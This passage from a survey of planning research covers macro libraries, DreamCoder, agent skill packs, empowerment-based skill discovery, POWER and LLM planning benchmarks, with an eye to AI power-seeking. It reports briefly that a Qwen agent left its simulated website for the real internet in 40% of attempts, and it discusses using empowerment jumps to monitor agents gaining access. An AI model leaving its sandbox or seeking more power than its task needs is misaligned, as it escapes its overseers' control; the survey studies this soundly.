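With the library, the search is about 20 times longer than without it if only one macro fits, but more than a thousand times shorter if two fit.

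The saving also depends on leaving most sequences out of the library. A planner that stored all 10,000 possible sequences of four actions could reach the goal in three steps, but it would have $10{,}000^3$ combinations to search, which is $10^{12}$ again.

Korf's program can store hundreds of macros without having to choose among them, because the position of the next piece determines which macro to use.

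A library can also slow a planner down even when it shortens the search, because checking whether each stored item applies takes time. Steven Minton named this the utility problem in 1988. He worked with PRODIGY, the planner that Knoblock also used, and gave it a way to learn rules for choosing among steps. He measured the value of a rule as

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of checking}.$$

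A rule that saves 100 milliseconds but applies to only one decision in 50 saves an average of two milliseconds per decision. If checking whether the rule applies takes three milliseconds per decision, PRODIGY runs faster without it.

According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, PRODIGY estimated the utility of each new rule and typically kept only about 20% of them. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains, close to its speed with handwritten rules. Learning rules worked better than learning macros in two of the three domains. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or conflicts between goals, rather than from successes. Zito-Wolf adds that good rules should bring exponentially larger savings on harder problems, but that Minton's data do not clearly show this.

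PRODIGY's estimates could also be wrong, because it judged some aspects of a rule's value from a single example and ignored how rules affected one another. According to *COMPOSER*, it could therefore learn a set of rules that made it up to ten times slower than before.

Soar had a similar weakness. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* describes how testing whether a single chunk (a learned rule) applies can take so long that learning slows the program down. In a magic-square puzzle, Soar learned only five chunks, but its time per action rose about 25-fold. Large numbers of rules have proved easier to manage. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* reports that programs can learn over a million rules by sharing the tests that rules have in common and skipping irrelevant ones.

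### Macros built from other macros

A macro can contain other macros. MACLEARN, a puzzle-solving program that Iba described in 1989, learned macros on easy problems and combined them into longer ones. It could then solve problems that were too hard for it to solve directly.

When macros contain other macros, a small library can describe a very long plan. If each macro runs the previous one twice, 40 macros can produce a trillion actions. The short recipe for the Tower of Hanoi has a similar structure. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) describes a planner that stores nine macros for each disk, one for every pair of starting and finishing pegs, including three that do nothing. The planner needs 360 macros for 40 disks and finds them in polynomial time.

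Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, call such a collection a macro plan if no macro contains itself. They show that a program can check whether a macro plan works without writing out every action, and can quickly look up any action in it. But Bäckström and Jonsson found that some long plans probably have no usable compact description.

Building macros in layers can also keep each search short. Suppose a planner with ten primitive actions searches all sequences of four and stores the 20 most useful as macros. It then searches all sequences of four again, now with 30 choices at each point, and stores 20 more. These can be up to 16 actions long. After five rounds, its longest macros contain 1,024 actions, and the five searches have covered

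$$10^4 + 30^4 + 50^4 + 70^4 + 90^4 \approx 97 \text{ million}$$

sequences. A computer that checks a billion a second would finish in a tenth of a second. A blind search for a single sequence of 1,024 actions would face $10^{1024}$.

This assumes that the planner can tell in each round which sequences will be useful later, and that the macros always work. Korf's program could identify useful sequences by checking whether the twists left the earlier pieces in place. If each macro from the first round works 95% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a macro made of 256 of them would work about twice in a million attempts.

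### DreamCoder's cycle of solving and compressing

*DreamCoder* (2020) presents a system that builds a layered library while learning to write computer programs. It starts with some basic functions and a set of tasks, such as turning one list of numbers into another. It then repeats three stages:

1. **Solving.** A neural network predicts which functions each task is likely to need, and the system uses these predictions to search for programs that solve the tasks.
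2. **Compressing.** The system looks for pieces that its solutions have in common. It adds a piece to the library as a new function if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
3. **Retraining.** It trains the network on its earlier solutions and on invented tasks, which it creates by running random programs written with the new library.

A new function makes later programs shorter but gives the search one more choice. Compression keeps out functions that would add more length than they save, and retraining helps the network pick the right functions from a larger library.

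The system worked in eight domains, including drawing pictures, building block towers and editing text. With ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In the list-processing domain, it learned to pick out elements of a list, used that to find the largest element, and used that to find the $n$th largest. It could then sort a list by finding the elements in order of size. The same program written with only the basic functions would be far too long to find by search. Runs that produced deeper libraries tended to solve more tasks.

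### Skills that language models write for themselves

Agents built on language models can store skills as code or as written instructions. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, plays Minecraft, a video game in which the player gathers materials and makes better and better tools. For each new task, the language model GPT-4 writes a short program, and Voyager saves it once it works so that later programs can call it. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. Without the skill library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages, which suggests that later skills depended on earlier ones.

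Agent Skill Induction, which Zora Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a similar approach for tasks on websites. It adds a skill to the library only after the agent has used that skill to repeat a task successfully. Agents with these skills completed about a quarter more tasks than agents without them.

By 2026, many agents used skill packs, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares human-prepared skill packs with ones that agents wrote for themselves. The agent wrote its own skills for a task in one session, then attempted the task in a fresh session with those skills but without the reasoning behind them. Across three combinations of model and software, human-prepared skills raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. The agents' own skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared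 with having no skills.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller average loss on the same benchmark, 1.3 points. It also notes that small models with human-prepared skills can match or beat larger models without them. Good skills can therefore make up for some lack of ability, but the agents on this benchmark could not write such skills themselves.

Other agents have done better. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that writes, stores and evaluates its own skills. These skills improved its performance on *SkillLearnBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend heavily on having the right skill, but human-written skills improved it more, to a success rate of 72.0%. Testing may explain part of the difference between these results, since Voyager and Agent Skill Induction also check that a skill works before keeping it. But the tasks differ too, so the comparison is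 only suggestive.

Agents also find it easier to write a skill for a task they can already see than to prepare skills for tasks they have not met. *SkillGenBench* (2026) tests both, using software repositories and long documents as source material. Agents had difficulty producing a reusable library in advance, and an agent needs such a library to spread the effort of learning over many problems.

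### Choosing the right skill from thousands

Even well-written skills help less when the agent has to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests that began with the right skills in the agent's workspace and an instruction to load them all. Performance fell when the agent had to decide which skills to load, because it often failed to load useful ones. It fell further when distracting skills were added, although there were only five skills in total, and again when the agent had to pick five from a collection of about 34,000. If the collection lacked the right skills, agents did little better than with no skills.

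This is a new form of the utility problem. PRODIGY lost time by checking rules that did not apply, while these agents mainly lost accuracy by overlooking good skills or picking poor ones. A larger library is more likely to contain the right skill, but it also contains more wrong ones.

One remedy is to remove skills that don't help, as Minton did with rules. *SkillLearnBench* reviewed the human-written skills from *SkillsBench* and found that agents rarely used some of them and succeeded just as often without them. Some of these skills covered things the agents could already do, and others were described so poorly that the agents did not recognise when to use them. *SkillLearnBench* removed or rewrote these skills before using the rest as a baseline.

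### A single gain or continued growth

*SkillsBench* and *MUSE-Autoskill* each compare an agent that has a set of skills with one that does not, so the gains they report from skill packs are single gains. These comparisons do not show whether skills keep compounding, with an agent using its first skills to build better ones, using those to build still better ones, and continuing to solve tasks that were previously out of reach.

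DreamCoder and Voyager provide better evidence of compounding, because both built new skills out of old ones over many rounds. But both ran in settings where an agent could quickly find out whether a skill worked, and where most tasks used the same small set of parts. An agent learning to win allies might wait months to find out whether an approach had worked, and by then it could have built several other skills on an approach that doesn't work.

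## Skills learned by maximising influence over the future

DreamCoder and Voyager kept a skill because it had helped with a task. An agent that practises before it knows its task needs another way to tell which skills are worth learning. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for skills that give them more influence over what happens next. These methods are relevant to the barrier argument because influence over the future is close to what power means in AI safety.

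### Measuring influence in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence called empowerment. It relies on entropy and mutual information, two ideas from information theory that *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines in bits. Entropy is uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three, because identifying the outcome takes three yes-or-no questions. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

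Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of $n$ actions and the state in which the agent ends up:

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $S_n$ is the state after $n$ actions, and $p$ gives the probability of each action sequence. Empowerment is high if different sequences reliably lead to different states. It is zero if every sequence leads to the same state, or if the agent lands in one of 20 cells at random whatever it does.

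In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. Suppose an agent can reach five cells of a building, or 20 with a key. The key raises its empowerment from $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits, to $\log_2 20$, about 4.3 bits. Each doubling of the number of reachable cells adds one bit.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the definition takes a maximum. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, picking all 100 equally often gives a mutual information of only 0.08 bits, because the outcome is nearly always the same. Picking the last action half the time raises it to one bit. The maximum therefore measures the influence the agent could have, however it actually behaves.

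Empowerment is hard to calculate over long periods. With ten actions and 27 steps, there are again $10^{27}$ sequences to consider. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while operating. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a faster approximation that treats actions as small changes and counts only effects proportional to their size. The approximation could miss an effect like unlocking a door, where one small action makes many new states reachable.

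### Turning the measure into skills

An agent can avoid considering every action sequence by measuring the influence of a small number of skills instead. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) did this in *Diversity is All You Need*, which introduced a method called DIAYN. One neural network controls the agent, and its input includes a label, $z$, that tells it which skill to perform. At first the labels mean nothing. Training gives them meaning by repeating four steps:

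1. The program picks a skill at random, with equal chances, and the agent follows it for a whole attempt.
2. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from each state the agent visits how likely it is that each skill was in use.
3. The agent receives a reward of $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $q(z \mid s)$ is the discriminator's probability for the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that skill at random.
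4. The program adjusts the discriminator to make better predictions and the agent to earn more reward.

With four skills, $p(z)$ is 0.25. A state that reveals nothing about the skill earns no reward. The reward is 1.85 bits if the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 90%, 2 bits if it gives 100%, and −2.3 bits if it gives only 5%. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, so raising it gives the choice of skill more influence over where the agent goes.

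DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can. This spreads the skills out, because when the agent moves very randomly, its skills are recognisable only if they stay far apart.

Simulated robots trained in this way learned to run, hop, flip and fall over. In several benchmark tasks, one of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, also learned how often to pick each skill. It increasingly picked the most distinctive skills, so the others got no practice and it soon used only a handful. DIAYN avoids this by picking every skill with equal probability.

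### Skills that differ without being useful

A robot can make its skills easy to tell apart by standing still in slightly different poses. Once the discriminator can identify every skill, the agent gains almost nothing by making them more different. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) traces this weakness to mutual information itself, which depends on whether states are distinguishable, not on how far apart they are.

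METRA measures distance by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. It learns a map, $\phi$, that turns each state into a point in a space with only a few dimensions, and it requires states one step apart to be at most one unit apart on the map. Each skill, $z$, is a direction on the map, and the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$(\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z.$$

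The agent gets more reward the further it travels in the chosen direction. Because the map has few dimensions, training uses them for the changes that take the most time steps. Bending a leg takes a few steps and crossing the floor takes many, so a robot learns to run in different directions rather than hold different poses.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images. When they trained a high-level controller to choose among the learned skills, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on five later tasks. An agent can also head for a particular goal without further training by choosing the skill that points towards it on the map.

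The map has a weakness that could matter for long plans. It gives each pair of states a single distance, which can be no larger than the number of steps in the shorter direction. If climbing a cliff takes 100 steps and falling off takes one, the top and bottom are at most one unit apart, so the agent gets little reward for the climb. It would likewise get little reward for spending years building a good reputation, because that reputation can be lost in a day.

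Later methods have found useful skills in other ways. *COLLIE* (2026) describes recent attempts to steer the search with prior knowledge or human preferences. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, which learns which features of its experience change most slowly, such as which region of a game it is in. For each feature, it learns one option that increases the feature and one that decreases it. Some slow changes, such as a timer counting down, have nothing to do with the agent, so Wayfarer also learns to infer from earlier and later images which action it took. This favours features it can control.

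On ten especially difficult Atari games, Wayfarer's median score was about 2.5 times that of a version without options, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high. In the detective game *Private Eye*, a single option learned to reach a gun, which takes about 600 primitive actions in the correct order. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in *Pitfall!*. Wayfarer does not maximise mutual information, so an agent can learn useful long steps without using empowerment as its reward.

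### Subgoals that ignore most of the situation

Many discovered skills are meant to recreate an entire state. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) gives the example of someone learning to ride a bicycle, who wants to repeat the balance and speed that worked but doesn't need to repeat the weather or the colour of their shirt. A robot that tied "grab the cup" to the position of everything else on the table would need a separate skill for every arrangement.

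Their agent estimates how novel each state is. When novelty rises sharply, it compares the new state with less novel ones from the same attempt to find which features caused the rise. In the simplest version, it replaces one feature at a time with its earlier value and checks whether the novelty falls. If the novelty came from holding a key, the new subgoal is to hold the key, and everything else in the image may vary. The agent then learns an option that achieves this subgoal and explores further from there.

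In a maze with a locked door, a taxi task and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method scored higher than the alternatives, including one that discovered subgoals in the same way but tried to match the whole image. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a typical subgoal applied in about 71 states. Some subgoals were useless because they depended on things the agent couldn't control, such as moving enemies. The method also uses existing image-processing software to divide each picture into candidate features, and an agent trying to build a company would have no such software to list the features of a business deal.

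### Behaviours that the skills leave out

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that even with perfect training, maximising mutual information does not produce every skill an agent might need. The paper describes each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state, giving more weight to earlier times. Each policy that maximises mutual information is optimal for some reward function. But except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, and any further skills are duplicates.

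Many more policies could each be best for some reward function, up to $|A|^{|S|}$ for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. With ten states and four actions, that is up to about a million policies, compared with at most ten skills. An agent that picks one skill for a whole task will therefore do worse than the best policy on many tasks. The theorem does not cover agents that switch between skills partway through, as METRA's high-level controller does. Switching can produce new behaviour, but it is not guaranteed to produce the behaviour the task needs.

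The same paper proves a more favourable result about learning later tasks. An agent that starts from the average behaviour of its skills is in the best position to adapt to a worst-case new reward function. The result assumes that the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, whereas real learning algorithms have to discover how to do that.

### Having influential skills and choosing to use them

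Designers can make an agent seek power by giving it empowerment as a goal in its own right. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the idea that organisms act to maintain or increase their empowerment. An agent built on this principle would pick up the key because it could then reach more cells, even if it had no use for any of them.

DIAYN instead rewards an agent when its choice of skill at the start of an attempt affects what happens, even if the agent has no influence left at the end. If each skill led to a different room and locked the agent inside, every skill would be perfectly recognisable from the agent's location and earn the full reward. Some skills that simulated robots learned, such as diving and falling over, may well have left them with fewer options than they began with.

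Training can still favour skills that gain access to new places. Suppose the agent in the building has to learn 20 skills but can reach only five cells. Four skills must share each cell, so the discriminator can give the correct one a probability of only 25%, and the reward is 2.3 bits. If the agent fetches the key first, each skill can have its own cell and earn 4.3 bits. With only five skills, each could have its own cell without the key, so the agent would have no reason to fetch it. Eysenbach and colleagues saw a similar effect when they started an agent in a narrow hallway. Using DIAYN, it learned skills that left the hallway and spread out in the room beyond.

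Training for influence can therefore give an agent abstract steps that gain influence without giving it the goal of using them. What it does with them depends on the process that later chooses among its skills. A controller rewarded for tidying one room might never use "fetch the key". If instrumental convergence holds, though, many controllers with other goals would use it, and they could find it as a single step instead of searching for the actions that make it up. This weakens the barrier argument even if training for skills doesn't affect the agent's goals. The experiments involved simulated robots, grids and video games, and none tested whether agents with such skills seek more power than their tasks require.

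### Empowerment and POWER

Turner and colleagues defined their own measure, written POWER, for the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. It is based on how well an agent could do at many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

The expectation averages over random reward functions, $R$. For each one, $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

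The same gain can look much larger on one measure than on the other. Suppose each cell in the building has a random reward between 0 and 1, and a very patient agent can go to the best cell it can reach and stay there. The best reward averages 0.83 with five reachable cells and 0.95 with 20. The key nearly doubles the agent's empowerment but raises its POWER by only about 14%, because an agent with five cells to choose from can usually find a fairly good one.

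Empowerment can also miss influence over what happens along the way. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives examples in which two states have the same empowerment at every number of steps, although one gives the agent more control. For example, a diner might choose between two lunches and later eat one of two dinners. At one restaurant her lunch determines her dinner, while at another she can choose the two separately. Her empowerment is one bit at lunch and one bit at dinner in both places, because it counts only the outcomes possible at that moment. But if each meal is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best pair averages 1.33 when she can choose separately and 1.23 when she cannot. POWER reflects this difference, and empowerment can too if researchers measure influence over the whole sequence of states.

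A weakness of POWER is that its value depends on which goals the average includes. Like the theorems, it also assumes optimal behaviour, so it can overstate what a limited planner could achieve.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

In text, there are too many possible observations to count, and two different sentences may describe the same state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method that deals with both problems. It converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then learns to score how well a later observation fits the present one, with and without the agent's action as an input. The difference between the two scores shows how much the action affected what followed.

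EELMA estimates the influence an agent has with its actual behaviour, which may be much less than the maximum in Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's definition. In text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi, where Song and colleagues could calculate the correct values, the estimates followed them closely. When agents stopped reasoning step by step before acting, their influence in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, agents with higher estimates tended to earn more reward on three of the four sites. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such pattern, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

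Song and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect an agent gaining access. They changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The negative value is an approximation error, since mutual information cannot be below zero. A monitor could use jumps like this to flag when an agent gains access, without a list of every kind of access to watch for. The jump does not show that the agent wanted more access than it needed, because it had to log in to do its tasks.

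The measure can also be high for agents that are failing. On the retail tasks in a customer-service benchmark, small models called tools that did not exist, and the varied error messages made them seem influential. On one WebArena site, the Qwen model left the simulated website for the real internet in 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. Both results are misleading as measures of ability. An alarm about an agent leaving its test environment would still be useful for safety monitoring, but alarms about imaginary tools would waste people's time. Song and colleagues add that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what others believe or decide, so it could miss an agent that gains power by persuading people.

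### Maximising a human's influence instead

Some researchers propose that an AI assistant should maximise a human's empowerment rather than its own. It could then be useful without guessing what the person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces this idea through several proposals since 2017 and proves that it can fail badly.

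In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. An assistant can give her a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so she has eight choices per step, or 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. Or the assistant can let her reach any of the four goals, which gives her only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the switches, which leaves her unable to achieve any of her goals.

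A related problem arises if someone secretly rewires a set of buttons so that each does another's job. The buttons carry as much information as before, but pressing the one for a goal no longer achieves it. This matters a great deal to a person who expects the button marked "stop" to stop the machine, but not to an agent learning its own skills, because the skill labels have no meaning until training gives them one.

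In 2026, Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure that avoids both problems. It combines the person's chances of achieving each goal on a list, so useless switches add nothing and scrambled buttons lower the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that a high score guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but that high empowerment doesn't guarantee any particular score. The assistant still needs a suitable list of goals and an accurate model of how the person would pursue them.

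Helping one person can also harm others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56% of randomly generated environments. An assistant that maximised the founder's empowerment might win her control of a supplier that her competitors also depend on.

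## Human language as a ready-made set of abstract steps

An agent that discovers skills for itself spends much of its practice on useless ones, such as falling over. A system that learns from human writing can start with steps that people have already tried and named. "Hire", "negotiate" and "publish" each stand for thousands of smaller actions, and people have been improving and teaching these activities for generations.

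A word like "hiring" has roughly the same three parts as an option. A manager can start hiring when she has a vacancy and the money to pay someone. She advertises, interviews candidates and makes an offer, and she stops when somebody accepts. Handbooks, news stories and complaints on internet forums describe all three parts and what tends to go wrong. The steps also fit inside one another. Interviewing is part of hiring, which is part of building a team, and people have written at length about each.

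But a word is much less exact than an option. "Negotiate" doesn't specify what to say next or guarantee where the negotiation will end.

### Levels that machines could not form

In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that DeepMind's program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead in Go. Driving to work, by comparison, takes tens of millions of decisions about how to move, he said. People cope by working at dozens of levels, from tiny movements of the steering wheel up to raising children and having a career. If each step broke down into three smaller ones, 16 levels would be enough to get from "drive to work" to 43 million movements. Russell thought that machines were mostly unable to create such levels or to move easily between them.

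His book lists discovering hierarchy among several breakthroughs that AI still needed, according to a summary by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Shah was not convinced that researchers had to make each of these breakthroughs first, because he could imagine learning alone producing powerful systems. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still counted decision-making over long timescales among the missing breakthroughs, and described current systems' language understanding as brittle and often parrot-like.

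Language models can now break everyday tasks into sensible steps at several levels, without any separate method for discovering hierarchy. They could learn this from text because people write at all of these levels, in recipes, project plans and biographies. This is closer to what Shah imagined, but it only partly answers Russell's point about creating levels, because the models mostly reuse levels that people created. Plenty of text explains how to plan a route, but hardly any describes the lowest-level steps, such as the small corrections that keep a car in its lane, so a robot has to learn those some other way.

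### From a familiar word to an available action

Suppose the founder asks an agent built on a language model to hire an engineer. The agent recalls the usual breakdown, which is to write a job description, advertise, interview and make an offer. It adapts this to her company, for example by dropping the office visit because she has no office. It then grounds each step, which means expressing it as actions the agent can take, such as sending an email or adding a calendar entry. It checks the results as it goes, and if nobody has applied after two weeks, it revises the plan, perhaps by suggesting a higher salary. The recalled breakdown serves as a method in HTN planning, but no expert has to write it for this planner.

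In early experiments, language models were much better at recalling how to break a task into steps than at turning those steps into actions that could be carried out. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 88 household tasks, such as "get glass of milk", giving them the task's name and one worked example of a different task. Human judges rated 78% of the plans from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, as correct, compared with 70% of plans that people had written through an interface that limited them to a fixed set of actions. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans could run in a simulated household. A plan might include an action the simulator didn't have, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", or leave out a necessary step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

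The researchers' program used a second language model to replace each step GPT-3 suggested with the one closest in meaning among the 47,522 steps that the simulator allowed. GPT-3 saw the replacement before it suggested the next step. The program also chose a worked example that resembled the task, such as shaving for the task of applying lotion. The share of plans that the simulator could carry out rose to 73%, while the share that judges rated as correct fell to 66%. Some of the new errors came from instructions that no single allowed step could match, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste.

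The finished plans had about seven steps on average. A blind search would have to choose among about $5 \times 10^{32}$ seven-step sequences. The program needed about 333,000 comparisons for a seven-step plan if GPT-3 generated one suggestion per step, and proportionally more if it generated several.

This procedure took no account of what was actually in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, a system for controlling a real robot in an office kitchen. Their motivating example was a person who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that cannot operate one. SayCan therefore chooses only among skills that the robot has learned, and gives each one a score:

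$$\text{score} = p(\text{skill is a useful next step}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds from here}).$$

The first probability comes from a language model and the second from the robot's own training. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the robot's chance of success might be 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

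In a copy of the kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% of the instructions successfully. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the probability that each skill would succeed from the robot's current state, SayCan planned correctly for only 67% of instructions in the copy. The difference was largest for instructions that depended on the state of the robot or the room, where including this probability raised correct plans from 18% to 64%.

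SayCan could make good plans from steps that it carried out badly. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers, it planned all 21 test instructions correctly but completed only a third of them. It also could do little to revise its plans, because it did not check whether a skill had worked.

Recent models may need less help breaking tasks down. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested models from the GPT-6 family as robot controllers, with and without a stage in which the model first divided the task into subtasks. The added stage took more time and did not improve performance, perhaps because the models were already dividing up the task as they worked.

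### Do the models plan or retrieve?

A model that writes a sensible plan for making breakfast may be working out what each action will do, or it may be reproducing breakfast plans from its training text. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built tests to distinguish these possibilities. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes 600 block-stacking problems from the Blocksworld. Each prompt states every action and the conditions for using it. The researchers then made disguised versions of the problems by changing only the names.

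In one disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The original rules allow the agent to pick up a block if the block is clear and on the table and the agent's hand is empty. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the disguised rules in full. They allow the agent to attack an object if the facts "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true. The correct plan has the same length and structure in both versions, and a conventional planner finds it equally easily.

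GPT-4 solved 34% of the ordinary problems and 4% of the disguised ones. The group concluded that language models worked by "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles plans they have seen. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found the same pattern in newer models. The best solved 63% of the ordinary problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary, it still solved only 10%. A model that could combine its abilities should have benefited more, since it could translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that one model tended to ignore the disguise and use the original Blocksworld actions.

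The gap began to close with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems, 53% of the disguised ones and 37% of those with random strings in place of the names. Kambhampati's group revised its description accordingly, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) calls o1 an "approximate reasoner". The model was still unreliable. It solved only 24% of a set of larger ordinary problems that required plans of at least 20 steps, and it usually gave a full plan even when a problem had no solution.

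Models from 2025 and 2026 do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, many much harder than PlanBench's. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The table shows how many problems each system solved with ordinary names and with random strings in their place.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Drop |
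|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | none |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner when the problems used ordinary names, and almost as many when they used random strings. Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. The models used far more computation than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds.

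A model might also recognise a renamed domain from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains this way, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, renaming should have hurt it much more in the domains it never recognised. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

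Results still vary between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when it wrote a formal description of each problem, revised it in response to error messages and passed it to a conventional planner. An agent that searches badly can still plan well if it can describe its problem to a program that searches better.

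The models also seem to depend on having a suitable strategy. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to build one tower from blocks buried in many others. The model found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, even when the researchers restated the problem as changes to an abstract graph, though it began to fail earlier in that version. In these problems, each buried block was in a different tower, so the model could dig them out one at a time. When two of them shared a tower, the model solved about as many problems, but the proportion with shortest plans fell from 21% to 10%. Hierarchical planners also have trouble when subgoals interact.

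A model can also know what each step does without knowing whether the steps can reach the goal. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how open models with up to 27 billion parameters answered 1,040 planning questions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action was possible and what it would change, but made little difference to answers about which goals were reachable and which facts any successful plan must bring about. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, every model did worse at planning than at answering questions about the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra averaged 60% on the questions and 50% on the planning tasks.

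### What the renaming test isolates

Renaming keeps the structure of a problem but stops a model from using what it knows about the words. The difference between its scores on the original and renamed versions measures how much it relies on that knowledge. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) isolated this effect by changing the names in the same 40 problems in stages. An older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 67.5% with no names changed, 47.5% with half of them changed and 40% with all of them changed. The shortest plans were the same in every version, so the extra failures must have come from the vocabulary.

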